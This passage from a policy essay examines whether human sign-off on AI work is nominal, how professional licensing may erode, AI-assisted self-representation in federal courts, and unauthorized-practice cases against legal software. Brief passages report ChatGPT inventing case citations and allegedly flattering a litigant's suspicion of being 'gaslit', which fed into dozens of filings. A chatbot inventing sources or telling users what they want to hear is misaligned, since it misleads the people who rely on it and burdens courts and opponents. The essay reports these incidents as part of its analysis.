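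If that is right, an oversight rule can be worse than no rule, because it makes people comfortable with a system they would otherwise have rejected. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score changes no sentences, the courts have no reason to use it, and if it changes some, the judges' discretion has not removed the worry about its errors.

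Blame also shifts down to the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the companies behind the system blamed its users. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

The argument applies fairly directly to licensing. Legislators worried about AI in medicine may be reassured that a doctor signs every prescription, and may not ask how good the AI is or how long the doctor spends on each one. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm. Licensing boards could ask for the same evidence, although they usually regulate the person who signs and have little say over the product.

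But much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check when they are made, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A lot of professional work is easier to check than to produce. A lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists, and an engineer can test whether a beam will carry its load without having chosen the beam. Green's pessimism probably fits diagnosis and sentencing much better than citations and arithmetic.

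### Supervision on paper before AI

Long before language models, professionals were signing for work they had not done. Some of these precedents support the prediction of nominal oversight better than others, and the most extreme one comes from health insurance.

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used software to compare each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses it accepted for it. Claims that did not match went to a doctor, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in that period. Cigna called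 the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that it had built the system to speed up payment and that its doctors did not reject claims without examining them.

Cigna's incentives resemble those in the model. Proper review of a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay. Signing denials in batches made them profitable. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that it would reject 17,800 more claims a year, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, and that only 5 percent of patients would appeal. If a $350 claim replaces the $20,000 loss in the model and λ stays at 5 percent, the best review time is zero even if every denial is wrong.

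Cigna's software was a list of rules, far simpler than current AI, and the company gained directly from each denial. An engineering firm does not gain when a beam fails. The case is therefore most useful as evidence about reviewers whose employers profit from one particular answer. A Maryland doctor took a $350 blood test that Cigna refused to cover. The doctor appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary.

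Physician oversight of nurse practitioners is a milder precedent. Nurse practitioners can diagnose and prescribe, but many states let them work only under a written agreement with a physician. In North Carolina, they need an agreement for their whole career, according to the American Association of Nurse Practitioners' *State Policy Fact Sheet* (2025). Martin and Alexander, in *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*, report a 2017 survey of 8,701 advanced practice nurses in 29 states that restrict at least some of these nurses. About one in five of those who worked under an agreement said they or their employer paid the physician a fee. Only about 4 percent paid to maintain an agreement themselves, at a median of $500 a month. One fee for setting up an agreement reached $50,000.

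The supervision was uneven. Half the nurses talked to their physician in person at least once a month, and 57 percent said the physician reviewed medical records. JUCM's *NPs Have Little Interaction With Supervising Physicians* reports less contact in a newer survey of 1,486 nurse practitioners in North Carolina. Forty-five percent said their supervising physician never reviewed their care plans or notes, and 35 percent had not had the physician at their site in the previous six months.

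These surveys come from interested parties. The national council of nursing boards designed the first, and two nurse practitioners ran the second. The American Medical Association, which represents physicians, cites a survey of more than 500 nurse practitioners in which most were satisfied with physician-led care. Even in Martin and Alexander's data, 94 percent of respondents had discussed at least one patient with someone on their physician team in the past month. Informal consultation seems to be common, but the formal review that the agreements are meant to provide is often missing.

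Thin supervision does not seem to have harmed patients much, because nurse practitioners are themselves competent, trained and licensed. *Unauthorized Practice*, by Engstrom and Knowlton, points to significant evidence that they provide high-quality care without supervision, and most states no longer require it. If AI becomes as dependable at some task as nurse practitioners are at theirs, nominal oversight of that task would not be especially dangerous, but it would mostly be a way for professionals to collect fees, which would give them a reason to lobby for keeping it. New York already bars fee-splitting and kickbacks between nurse practitioners and the physicians they collaborate with, according to guidance from the New York State Education Department.

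Engineers have gone furthest in trying to forbid nominal oversight, which they call "plan stamping". The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has condemned it for decades. In one case, an engineer agreed to review another engineer's report and seal the certification for a fee. NSPE thought this looked like plan stamping on its face, though some states allow a successor engineer to review and seal another engineer's work under strict procedures.

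NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies the same principle to software. An experienced environmental engineer used an unfamiliar AI tool to draft plans for groundwater infrastructure, gave them a cursory review and sealed them. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board judged the engineer's conduct unethical, relying on an NSPE definition under which an engineer who only reviews drawings after they are prepared, with no part in developing them, is not in responsible charge. Taken literally, that definition rules out much careful checking as well as nominal oversight.

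But the same engineer had also gathered information for a report, used AI to draft it, refined the text with a few prompts and checked it thoroughly. The board found that this report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control, though it criticised the engineer for uploading the client's data without permission and leaving out citations. If a few prompts count as taking part in the work, almost any user of AI can meet the definition, and the quality of oversight again depends entirely on the checking. An ethics opinion also cannot take away a licence. The errors in the plans came to light because the client could spot them, which most people who rely on sealed drawings cannot do.

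Lawyers' duties leave more room for nominal oversight. Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules, which the states adapt, covers people without law licences who work for lawyers. The Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* requires a supervising lawyer to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that an assistant's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations, but it does not require the lawyer to read every document. Under the last part of the ABA's *Rule 5.3*, a supervising lawyer is also responsible for an assistant's misconduct if the lawyer learns of it in time to limit the damage and fails to act. On its own, that part would give lawyers a reason not to check, but the duty to make reasonable efforts limits how much ignorance can protect them.

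In July 2024, the ABA issued Formal Opinion 512 on lawyers' use of AI. According to the legal-AI vendor Vaquill, which quotes the opinion, a lawyer who relies on a tool's output without an "appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could breach the duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task, so a lawyer may reasonably check less as the tool improves, as the reviewer in the model does. Ezel's *What do the ethics rules require of a lawyer*, a vendor's summary of the same opinion, adds that lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they actually spend.

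The reviewer in the model loses $5 for every minute spent checking, as a lawyer on a fixed fee would. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns money by checking and so has a reason to check too much. Clients will push for fixed fees once AI does the drafting, and fixed fees may then shorten reviews more than any change in the ethics rules would.

Lawsuits also have a check that most professional work lacks, because an opponent gains from finding mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), opposing counsel could not find several cases cited in a brief because ChatGPT had invented them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. An opponent will look up a citation but has no reason to point out a good argument that the AI left out, so such omissions are likely to stay hidden.

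### What a name on the file still does

Even a brief review may be worth having if a named person can lose a licence over it. Elish criticises how blame falls on operators but still thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

In the model, the threat of losing a licence can considerably reduce errors. If losing it would cost the reviewer $1 million in future earnings, and one missed error in 1,000 leads to revocation, each missed error carries an extra expected penalty of $1,000, on top of the $1,000 that the reviewer already bears when λ is 5 percent. With errors in 5 percent of files, the best review time rises from zero to only seven minutes, but that halves the share of files that go out wrong, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. The high prices that *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* expects would strengthen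 this effect, because reviewers would lose more income if their licences were revoked.

Accountability can also improve the work of a reviewer who never opens a file, by giving the reviewer a reason to choose a more accurate tool. At a λ of 5 percent, a tool that makes errors in 5 percent of files costs that reviewer $50 per file in expected penalties, and one that makes errors in 1 percent costs $10. The reviewer would pay up to $40 more per file for the better tool. This works only if the person who signs also chooses the software, and in a large hospital or insurance company somebody else usually does.

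Raising λ directly would strengthen the effect. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* suggests a credential whose holder would be strictly liable for the AI output they sign, meaning liable even without negligence. This corresponds to a λ of 1, which produces the thirty-minute review in the model. In practice, the holder would buy insurance, and a policy that charged every reviewer the same premium would remove most of the incentive to review carefully. To preserve that incentive, insurers would have to know who reviews carefully and charge them less.

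Licensing boards and insurers might be able to detect when professionals approve work they have barely reviewed, because software keeps records. ProPublica could report that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim only because Cigna kept spreadsheets of how many claims each doctor had cleared and sent its doctors a monthly scorecard. An engineer reviewing paper drawings left no such record. North Carolina already requires engineers to keep records that cover their validation procedures. A board or insurer that also asked for review times could identify an engineer who sealed thirty sets of drawings in a morning, without waiting for a structural failure.

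The Cigna case suggests that putting a licensed professional's name on a decision isn't enough to ensure careful review. The doctors were licensed, their names appeared on the denial letters, and state rules already expected them to examine each case. They still denied claims quickly, presumably because few patients appealed, Cigna had designed the process, and its legal department had approved it. Where the employer sets the pace, professionals will review cases carefully only if the threat to their licence outweighs the threat to their job.

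## The case that licensing will be eroded

The arguments for delay and for nominal oversight both assume that clients will keep going to licensed professionals. In *The Future of the Professions*, Richard and Daniel Susskind (2018) expect many clients to get their expertise elsewhere. They argue that nobody can know everything, so when expertise was available only in books and in people's heads, society struck a "grand bargain" with the professions. Professions often got exclusive rights to certain work in return for maintaining the knowledge behind it. The Susskinds think online systems can now share much of that knowledge directly, and that the bargain serves people badly because most cannot afford a first-rate professional.

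Susskind and Susskind predict that, for some time, professionals will use technology to do their old work more efficiently while other systems take over parts of it, and that most of those affected will move to new tasks. In the long run, they expect most professionals to be replaced. In a 2016 article, they forecast that this would happen "within decades", with less-expert people, new kinds of experts and high-performing systems taking over. Only one of the six models they describe for sharing expertise involves no humans. In another, a nurse practitioner with diagnostic software does work that used to require a doctor.

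Part of the argument is that the law reserves tasks for professionals, while clients want outcomes. Legal Futures' *Susskind* reports on a paper in which Richard Susskind criticises professionals for listing the tasks a machine cannot do and concluding that they are safe. No robot can make a closing speech to a judge, for example, but if a court takes written submissions online and issues its decision electronically, the dispute ends without a speech. When clients can get the outcome another way, they stop needing the reserved task, even though the law still restricts who can do it.

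Legislatures hardly ever repeal licences, as Carollo and colleagues found, so erosion would mostly have to happen while the licence remains in force.

### Expertise sold as a product

In 1988 Richard Susskind helped build a commercial program that showed users whether a British statute on hidden damage applied to them and when it was too late to sue. The program contained the knowledge of Phillip Capper, the leading expert on the statute, and turned a professional service into a product that people could use without consulting him. Capper could still practise, but a licence protects someone in his position from this competition only if the authorities treat the product as unauthorized practice, as some lawyers have urged them to do with LegalZoom's legal forms.

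Tax software is the largest example. By the Susskinds' count, almost 48 million Americans used online tax preparation systems, roughly a third of the people who file a return. Most of these users seem to have switched from filling out paper forms themselves, not from paid preparers. Paid preparers completed roughly half of individual returns around 1990, when home tax software was new, and about six in ten by the mid-2000s. They still submit slightly more than half of the returns filed electronically.

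The tax case is also a weak test of licensing, because most states let anyone prepare a return for money. The Internal Revenue Service tried to require preparers to pass a competency test and take continuing education, but in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled in *Loving v. IRS* that the agency lacked the authority. Paid preparers thus kept their customers for decades with very little legal protection, presumably because some clients had complicated returns and others just wanted somebody else to deal with it. Unlike the software of that period, current AI can discuss an unusual deduction with a client.

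### When nobody asks for the signature

Home appraisers had stronger legal protection and lost more. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress required a state-licensed or state-certified appraiser to value the property behind many mortgage loans, and the states set up licensing systems to match. Bank regulators then let lenders do without an appraiser for loans below a certain size, which was $250,000 from 1994 and rose to $400,000 for homes in 2019. These smaller loans need only an "evaluation", which an unlicensed employee may prepare with the help of an automated valuation model, software that estimates a price from sales records and other data.

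Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy a large share of American mortgages, went further and, from about 2017, waived the appraisal on many loans for which their own data supported the price. At the height of the refinancing boom of 2020 and 2021, they did so for roughly two loans in five. The share fell when refinancing slumped, but they still grant waivers.

Every state still licenses appraisers, and an unlicensed person still cannot sign an appraisal, but fewer loans now require one. Lenders and mortgage buyers wanted to know what a house was worth, and once they trusted a cheaper way to find out and regulators agreed, appraisers had no other customers for that signature. A licence therefore protects a profession less than it appears to when it relies on a third party to insist on the signature. Building departments and insurers could likewise stop requiring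 an engineer's seal if they came to trust software that checks structural designs.

Lenders must still check home valuations made without an appraiser. Under a federal rule in force since October 2025, those that use automated valuation models for home loans must test random samples of the results, guard against manipulated data and avoid conflicts of interest. Appraisers looked at one house at a time, often under pressure from a lender who wanted the sale to go through. Sampling can reveal that a model overvalues a whole neighbourhood, which no single appraiser would see, but it will miss a rotten roof on an individual house.

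Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, makes a similar prediction about law in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). Allensworth expects lawyers to resist, but predicts that a lot of what now counts as practising law will come to be seen as something else, which AI can provide without a licence. One of Allensworth's examples of work that ChatGPT already does is writing a contract for funeral services. If that happens, licensing would erode without any change to the statute, because "the practice of law" would cover less work.

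Allensworth shares only part of the Susskinds' view. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), Allensworth calls American licensing "terrible and totally broken" but defends licences in principle where bad work could do real harm or clients cannot judge what they are getting. Allensworth objects to boards on which members of a profession decide what may compete with it. One such board stopped veterinary technicians from offering a pet-sitting service that included giving medicines because no veterinarian would be on site, although the pets' owners had been giving the same medicines themselves.

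### A win for the optometrists

Online eye tests should have been an easy case for the erosion of licensing. In 2015 Opternative, a Chicago start-up, began selling a vision test that people took at home with a computer and a phone. A licensed ophthalmologist still reviewed the results and signed the prescription. Optometrists objected that a vision test will miss diseases such as glaucoma, which a clinic visit can also reveal.

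The American Optometric Association complained to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the test in 2016, and the same year South Carolina's legislature overrode the governor's veto to ban prescriptions based solely on this kind of test. The FDA warned the company in 2017 that it was selling a medical device without clearance, and in 2019 the company, by then called Visibly, withdrew the test. In 2022 the FDA cleared a Visibly product for adults aged 22 to 40, as an aid to an eye-care provider.

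The profession gained about seven years and a narrower product. Licensing alone was not enough, because a licensed doctor signed every prescription the company issued, so the profession also needed a new state law and a federal safety agency. The optometrists' fair point about glaucoma supports regular eye examinations, but it is less clear that a healthy 25-year-old should need one to replace a pair of glasses.

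A board can also stop a small newcomer just by requiring a licence. Allensworth watched Tennessee's alarm installers' board deal with a programmer who was selling schools and hospitals an AI system that recognised the faces of people they wanted to keep out. The board decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to need a licence. The programmer said that getting one would have taken months, that competitors caught up, and that the business was effectively finished. A company the size of OpenAI would have had lawyers at the board's meeting. By 2025, Allensworth was describing alarm installation as an occupation that Tennessee had licensed "until recently".

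### Changing who may hold the licence

Legislators can also exempt AI openly. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has drafted a bill that would go beyond exemption and license AI companies as health-care providers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the September 2026 version, under which a company would get a provisional licence for two years and keep it if its system did at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide on the application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. At the highest level, the AI could diagnose and prescribe without a human supervising individual cases.

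This bill would keep the licence requirement but end doctors' exclusive hold on licences. It would also let a regulator revoke a licence. The automatic approval undermines that power, because an understaffed state office would end up granting licences based on whatever companies swore to.

Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and some states have moved in the opposite direction. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. For now, legislatures seem the least likely source of erosion, at least where patients are concerned.

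A milder reform would license people with less training. In *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI* (2025), the federal appeals judge Stephanos Bibas recommends this for law, along with much wider use of AI. Washington State tried it with technicians who could help with divorce and child custody. Bibas thinks the permitted work was too narrow to make much difference, and in 2020 the state's supreme court voted to wind the programme down.

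### People who represent themselves

The simplest way around a licensing rule is to do the work yourself. Unauthorized-practice rules have always allowed people to represent themselves, but few used to try it in federal court because writing a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, is hard. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied about 4.6 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer stayed at about 11 percent for nearly two decades, then rose from 11.4 percent in the 2023 fiscal year to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

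The timing and the kinds of cases both suggest that AI is a cause of the rise. The rise is concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is telling the story clearly in the first document, and is almost absent from areas such as patent infringement. But none of this shows that any particular person used AI, so researchers have looked at the documents.

Kalish (2026) writes in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that two studies found AI-flagged writing in over 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers, but neither study measured exactly that.

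Shah and Levy drew 200 federal complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers, so some of the flagged ones will be the work of lawyers using AI. It probably contains too many lawyers' complaints, because it comes from a public archive that depends on uploads, mostly by lawyers, journalists and researchers. Since the 18 percent is based on 36 flagged complaints out of 200, the true figure for that archive could plausibly be from 13 to 24 percent.

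The detector did well on the best test available. It flagged one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Pangram's published benchmark did not use legal text, and that detectors tend to flag the writing of non-native English speakers. The result on the 800 complaints largely answers the first objection with respect to false alarms. It answers the second less well, since people without lawyers wrote relatively few of those complaints. The paper also cites a test of AI detection in which paraphrasing the text cut accuracy from 70.3 percent to 4.6 percent. Missing AI-written text in this way would make 18 percent an underestimate.

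Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined only people representing themselves, in 12,842 complaints about civil rights and a group of other federal statutes. Cohen-Sasson's detector uses three features of AI prose: sentences of more even length, a higher density of words that AI overuses, and a more varied vocabulary. It ranks each complaint on each feature and flags those whose ranks average above the 75th percentile. Some people write like that anyway, so the method also flags complaints from before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson subtracts that background rate and finds a net increase of 13.9 percent among free-form complaints and 4.3 percent among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose. Before the subtraction, about 17.5 percent of free-form complaints in finished cases were flagged, which may be the source of the reported figure for this study.

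This detector is cruder than Pangram, but readers can see how it works. The result ranges from 10.3 percent with a stricter cut-off to 15.4 percent with a looser one. The share of complaints with all three features rose from 2.1 to 8.3 percent, which is hard to explain as a gradual change in style. The method is a poor guide to any single document, because roughly a fifth of the flagged complaints would probably have been flagged without AI. Neither detector can pick up someone who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint in their own words.

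The AI-flagged complaints look more professional, with a median of six legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 for the others, but courts dismissed more of them, 61.1 percent against 53.6 percent. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI makes complaints sound more legal when judges are looking for specific facts, and that a chatbot that agrees with its user can make a weak claim feel strong. Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before and after AI and find similar outcomes, with wins still below 1 percent. The findings are compatible because a 7.5-point gap in about a sixth of the cases would hardly move the overall rate. Because there are more cases, more people get something, and settlements within six months of filing rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900.

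### Did the lawyers lose any clients?

The biggest problem for the erosion view is that lawyer-filed cases have not fallen much, if at all. Shah and Levy find them essentially flat. Cohen-Sasson, using a different baseline, finds a drop of about 1,000 a quarter, or 3.2 percent, while self-represented plaintiffs' cases rose by about 2,300. Even if every client lawyers lost had switched to AI, they would account for less than half of that increase. In one of the two categories Cohen-Sasson studied closely, the decline also began before ChatGPT. Most of the new self-represented plaintiffs, it seems, would otherwise have done nothing. Bibas cites surveys in which Americans take no action on nearly 30 percent of their legal problems. Such self-help could grow enormously and leave the licensed market intact, much as tax software did.

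AI may create work for lawyers. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports a 49 percent rise in self-represented employment lawsuits in 2025, by one law firm's count. Employers usually hire lawyers to defend these suits. In the cases Shah and Levy could follow, filings and other recorded events in the first six months rose 38 percent per self-represented case and 23 percent per case with lawyers.

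The comparison with clients who would have done nothing has limits. The number of clients can stay flat even when some switch, if new clients replace those who leave. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who obtained a fee waiver also fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent, which suggests that the newcomers are not especially poor and that some might have been able to pay a lawyer something.

In the lawsuit that Kalish describes, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that Graciela Dela Torre's lawyer said a signed settlement ruled out reopening a disability claim, and that ChatGPT agreed with Dela Torre's suspicion of having been "gaslit". The insurer says Dela Torre then fired the lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings, one with an invented citation. If that is right, Dela Torre lost the one person whose job included telling the client no. The opponent and the judge still checked the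 work, but by then the filings had already cost everyone money.

According to Georgetown Law's critique, rising household debt and the federal government's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025 may explain the surge without AI. Debt is a poor explanation because people who fall behind on bills become defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled. Weaker enforcement could well explain part of the jump in 2025, but not the rise in 2024.

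Paying clients may also want to deal with a person. John Flood, a legal academic quoted by Legal Futures, replies to Richard Susskind that professionals offer counsel as well as outcomes. Lawpath, which sells legal services online, says in the Law Gazette that it struggled to sell a service without a lawyer and succeeded once it added one. Lawpath has an interest in that conclusion, and its experience may predate current AI. Susskind warns lawyers, in ABA Journal's *The Modern Law Library*, not to overestimate how attached clients are to human lawyers when they only want to stay out of legal trouble.

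Federal court records cover too little of lawyers' work to settle the matter. Suppose that defending each of the roughly 18,000 extra self-represented cases in 2025 took a lawyer 40 hours, a figure chosen only for scale. That would occupy about 400 of the country's more than 1.3 million lawyers for a year, so the loss of those clients would be hard to notice. State courts hear over 90 percent of civil cases, and a great deal of legal work never reaches a court. Someone who would once have paid $500 for a will and now writes it with a chatbot leaves no record that a researcher could count, and any mistake in the will may not be found until the person has died.

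## Whether unauthorized-practice enforcement can stop software

A company whose chatbot writes wills can take work from lawyers only as long as the authorities let it operate. State bars and prosecutors can use unauthorized-practice rules against unlicensed people who do legal work, and since the 1990s lawyers have tried to use the same rules against software. They have won rulings and forced changes to products, but they have seldom kept a widely used product out of a state for long.

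### Information and advice

American courts generally let anyone give legal information, such as an explanation of what a trust does, but let only lawyers give legal advice, such as telling a particular widow to put her house in one. New York's highest court relied on something like this distinction in 1967, when it refused to ban *How to Avoid Probate!*, a bestseller full of legal forms. Its author, Norman Dacey, was not a lawyer, but he was addressing the public and had no relationship with any particular reader.

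People who help others fill in forms come closer to unauthorized practice. Courts have often asked whether they act only as scriveners, who write down what others dictate. In *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), the Florida Supreme Court let the owner of a typing service sell divorce forms and type in what her customers had written, but barred her from helping them choose a form or answering their questions about it. Rhode and Ricca point out in *Protecting the Profession or the Public* that under such rulings, a form service may not correct an obvious error or tell a customer where to file a paper. A typist apparently may not fix a wedding date entered in the box for the date of birth.

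The statutes give little guidance on what counts as practicing law. Some states prohibit the practice of law without defining it, and some define it as whatever lawyers do. Others list examples and add a catch-all, such as any action taken for others "in any matter connected with the law". Read literally, that phrase would cover much of what accountants and insurance agents do.

The scrivener test is hard to apply to document software. A will-writing program might ask whether the user has children under 18 and, if so, insert a clause naming a guardian. The program copies down the guardian's name as a typist would, but somebody decided in advance that parents of minors need the clause. Judges have disagreed about whether that decision is general information, like a paragraph in Dacey's book, or advice to the particular parent.

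A chatbot is less like a typist than a form program is, because it can take in a user's whole story, recommend a course of action and draft a clause that nobody wrote in advance. Under the traditional test, its work looks much more like advice.

### Document software in court

One of the earliest software cases concerned Quicken Family Lawyer, a Parsons Technology program with more than 100 legal forms. The Texas committee that polices unauthorized practice sued, and in January 1999 a federal judge barred Parsons from selling the program in the state. The judge accepted that no single feature amounted to practising law, but thought that together the features went beyond a book of forms. The program suggested which documents a user needed, added or removed whole clauses based on the user's answers, and gave an impression of reliability that might mislead people.

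Texas legislators disagreed with the ban, and within months they changed the definition of practising law to exclude books, software and websites that clearly state they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. In June a federal appeals court threw out the ban. The exemption required only a disclaimer, so nobody had to check the quality of the program's wills.

LegalZoom, which sells wills, incorporation papers and other documents online, faced unauthorized-practice claims in several states. In Missouri, customers brought a class action, and in 2011 a federal judge refused to end the case in the company's favour. The judge reasoned that selling blank forms was lawful, but LegalZoom's customers answered questions and received a finished document. The judge objected to the role of the company's employees, who wrote the program's branching questions and checked the answers, rather than to the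 use of the internet. The parties then settled, and Rhode and Ricca note that the settlement did not ban the service.

The Missouri reasoning could encourage companies to check customers' answers less. If having employees check them helps turn a form into legal practice, a company can slightly lower its risk by doing less of it. The effect may be small because the programming would still count against the company, but a rule meant to protect clients should not discourage companies from catching errors such as a misspelled beneficiary's name.

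In South Carolina, a former state attorney general sued LegalZoom in the state supreme court. The judge the court appointed to hear the evidence found that the software recorded customers' answers word for word, as a scrivener would, and that its forms resembled the self-help forms that courts and state agencies already offered online. In 2014, the court approved a settlement that let the company keep operating.

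The North Carolina dispute lasted longest. The State Bar sent LegalZoom a cease-and-desist letter in 2008, but the company kept selling and in 2011 sued the Bar for a ruling that its service was lawful. The Bar counterclaimed that the service was the practice of law. In February 2015, a US Supreme Court ruling against the state's dental board strengthened LegalZoom's position. The board had been sending similar letters to people who whitened teeth without a dental licence. The court held that a licensing board run by practising members of the profession is not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. LegalZoom brought an antitrust claim against the State Bar a few months later, and the two sides settled by October.

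North Carolina Superior Court's *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. N.C. State Bar* (2015) records the terms. The parties agreed that software which generates a document from a consumer's answers falls outside the practice of law, provided that LegalZoom met six conditions. It had to:

- show customers the blank template or the finished document before they paid;
- have a lawyer licensed in North Carolina review every template, including every optional part;
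- tell customers that the forms were no substitute for a lawyer;
- disclose its legal name and address;
- accept liability, without disclaimers or limits on damages;
- let North Carolina customers bring disputes in their own state.

The conditions were to last two years or until new legislation passed, which both sides promised to support. Neither side admitted anything, and both could have resumed the dispute if no law had passed. In 2016 the legislature wrote similar conditions into statute.

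These terms provide better oversight than the Texas disclaimer because a lawyer has to review the product and the company cannot limit its liability for errors. In the reviewer model used earlier, the ban on limiting liability raises the provider's share of the loss, the change that reduced errors most. The lawyer's task is also manageable. A template with 30 optional clauses can produce over a billion different documents, but the lawyer has to read only the clauses, although this means missing some that conflict with each other. A chatbot has no templates for a lawyer to review, so applying North Carolina's approach to one would mean testing samples of its output, which the 2015 terms did not provide for.

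### A robot lawyer and some volunteers

Joshua Browder founded DoNotPay in 2015 to contest parking tickets and later advertised it as a robot lawyer. In January 2023 he planned to have the AI coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. He called it off, saying state bar officials had warned that it could lead to jail. A Chicago law firm also sued the company for practising law without a licence. A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2023 because the firm could not show that it had lost a client or suffered any other concrete harm because of DoNotPay.

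The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) penalized DoNotPay over its advertising, not for practising law without a licence. The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. Under an order that became final in early 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000, had to notify past subscribers, and may not claim to perform like a real lawyer unless it has the evidence. It may still sell its service. The FTC case depended on whether the product worked as advertised, which unauthorized-practice cases rarely examine.

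*Upsolve v. James* tested whether free speech protects unlicensed legal advice. Upsolve, a nonprofit known for free bankruptcy software, wanted to train volunteers to help New Yorkers with the tick-box form for answering a debt collection suit. In 2022 a federal judge in Manhattan granted an injunction protecting the volunteers from prosecution. The appeals court vacated the injunction in September 2025. It accepted that the advice was speech but held that the state's rule against unlicensed practice did not single out speech for its content. The trial court had therefore used too strict a test, and the appeals court sent the case back for it to apply a less strict one. Upsolve could still win, but the ruling makes it harder for an AI company to defend legal advice as free speech in New York.

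The human volunteers in that case had a short script and dealt with one form. If they need a court's protection to explain a tick-box, a chatbot that explains the same box is in no better legal position. In practice, though, millions of people can ask a chatbot without anybody stopping them.

### Who complains, and about what

Court rulings give a misleading picture of enforcement because so few cases reach a judge. In the summer of 2013, Rhode and Ricca surveyed enforcement officials and got 47 responses from 42 states and Washington, D.C. Many respondents skipped some questions, so most of the survey's percentages are based on 30 to 40 answers.

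Nearly half of respondents said that most or almost all of their cases ended informally, typically with a warning or a cease-and-desist letter. In 88 percent of the jurisdictions that answered, ten or fewer cases a year went to court, so judges have few chances to decide whether the letters were justified.

In 13 of 31 jurisdictions, lawyers made up at least half of those who complained about unauthorized practice. Sixty-nine percent of respondents could not recall any serious injury in the past year, and almost all of those who could named immigration fraud, typically by someone who took a large fee from an undocumented immigrant and did nothing. Even so, 84 percent thought that unauthorized practice threatened the public, and 78 percent thought that it threatened lawyers.

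The Virginia state bar's ethics counsel told Rhode and Ricca that the bar had been unable to prove that nonlawyers did any harm by preparing routine documents. The bar still held that companies such as LegalZoom were practising law.

These figures fit Friedman's suspicion that licensing serves license holders, but they are weaker evidence that unlicensed work is safe than they look. Officials mostly hear about work that has gone badly wrong, as the New Mexico bar's counsel pointed out, and a defect in a will may go unnoticed for thirty years. Missouri's counsel said she did not know how often such work went wrong or how often it went right. Customer complaints had also become more common since Rhode's earlier survey, which covered 1979 and found that only 2 percent of some 1,188 investigations, inquiries and complaints came from customers and involved a specific injury.

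Rhode and Ricca reviewed 103 decisions about nonlawyers from the ten years before their study. Judges analysed whether the conduct had caused or could cause actual harm in only a quarter of them, and considered whether it met a public need in 11 percent. More than half of the decisions arose within another dispute, not from a case brought by a bar or prosecutor.

Three quarters of the officials thought they had halted the practice in at least three quarters of their cases. They were judging their own work, but their estimate is plausible because most of their targets were individuals or small businesses, who would probably stop after a stern letter from the bar. But LegalZoom got such a letter in North Carolina and kept selling for seven years. By 2012 it had served more than 2 million customers nationwide.

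### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

No court has decided whether a general-purpose chatbot can practise law. The leading case began in March 2026, when the insurer Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over ChatGPT's part in the Dela Torre litigation. The complaint's claims are allegations, except where court records of the earlier cases confirm them.

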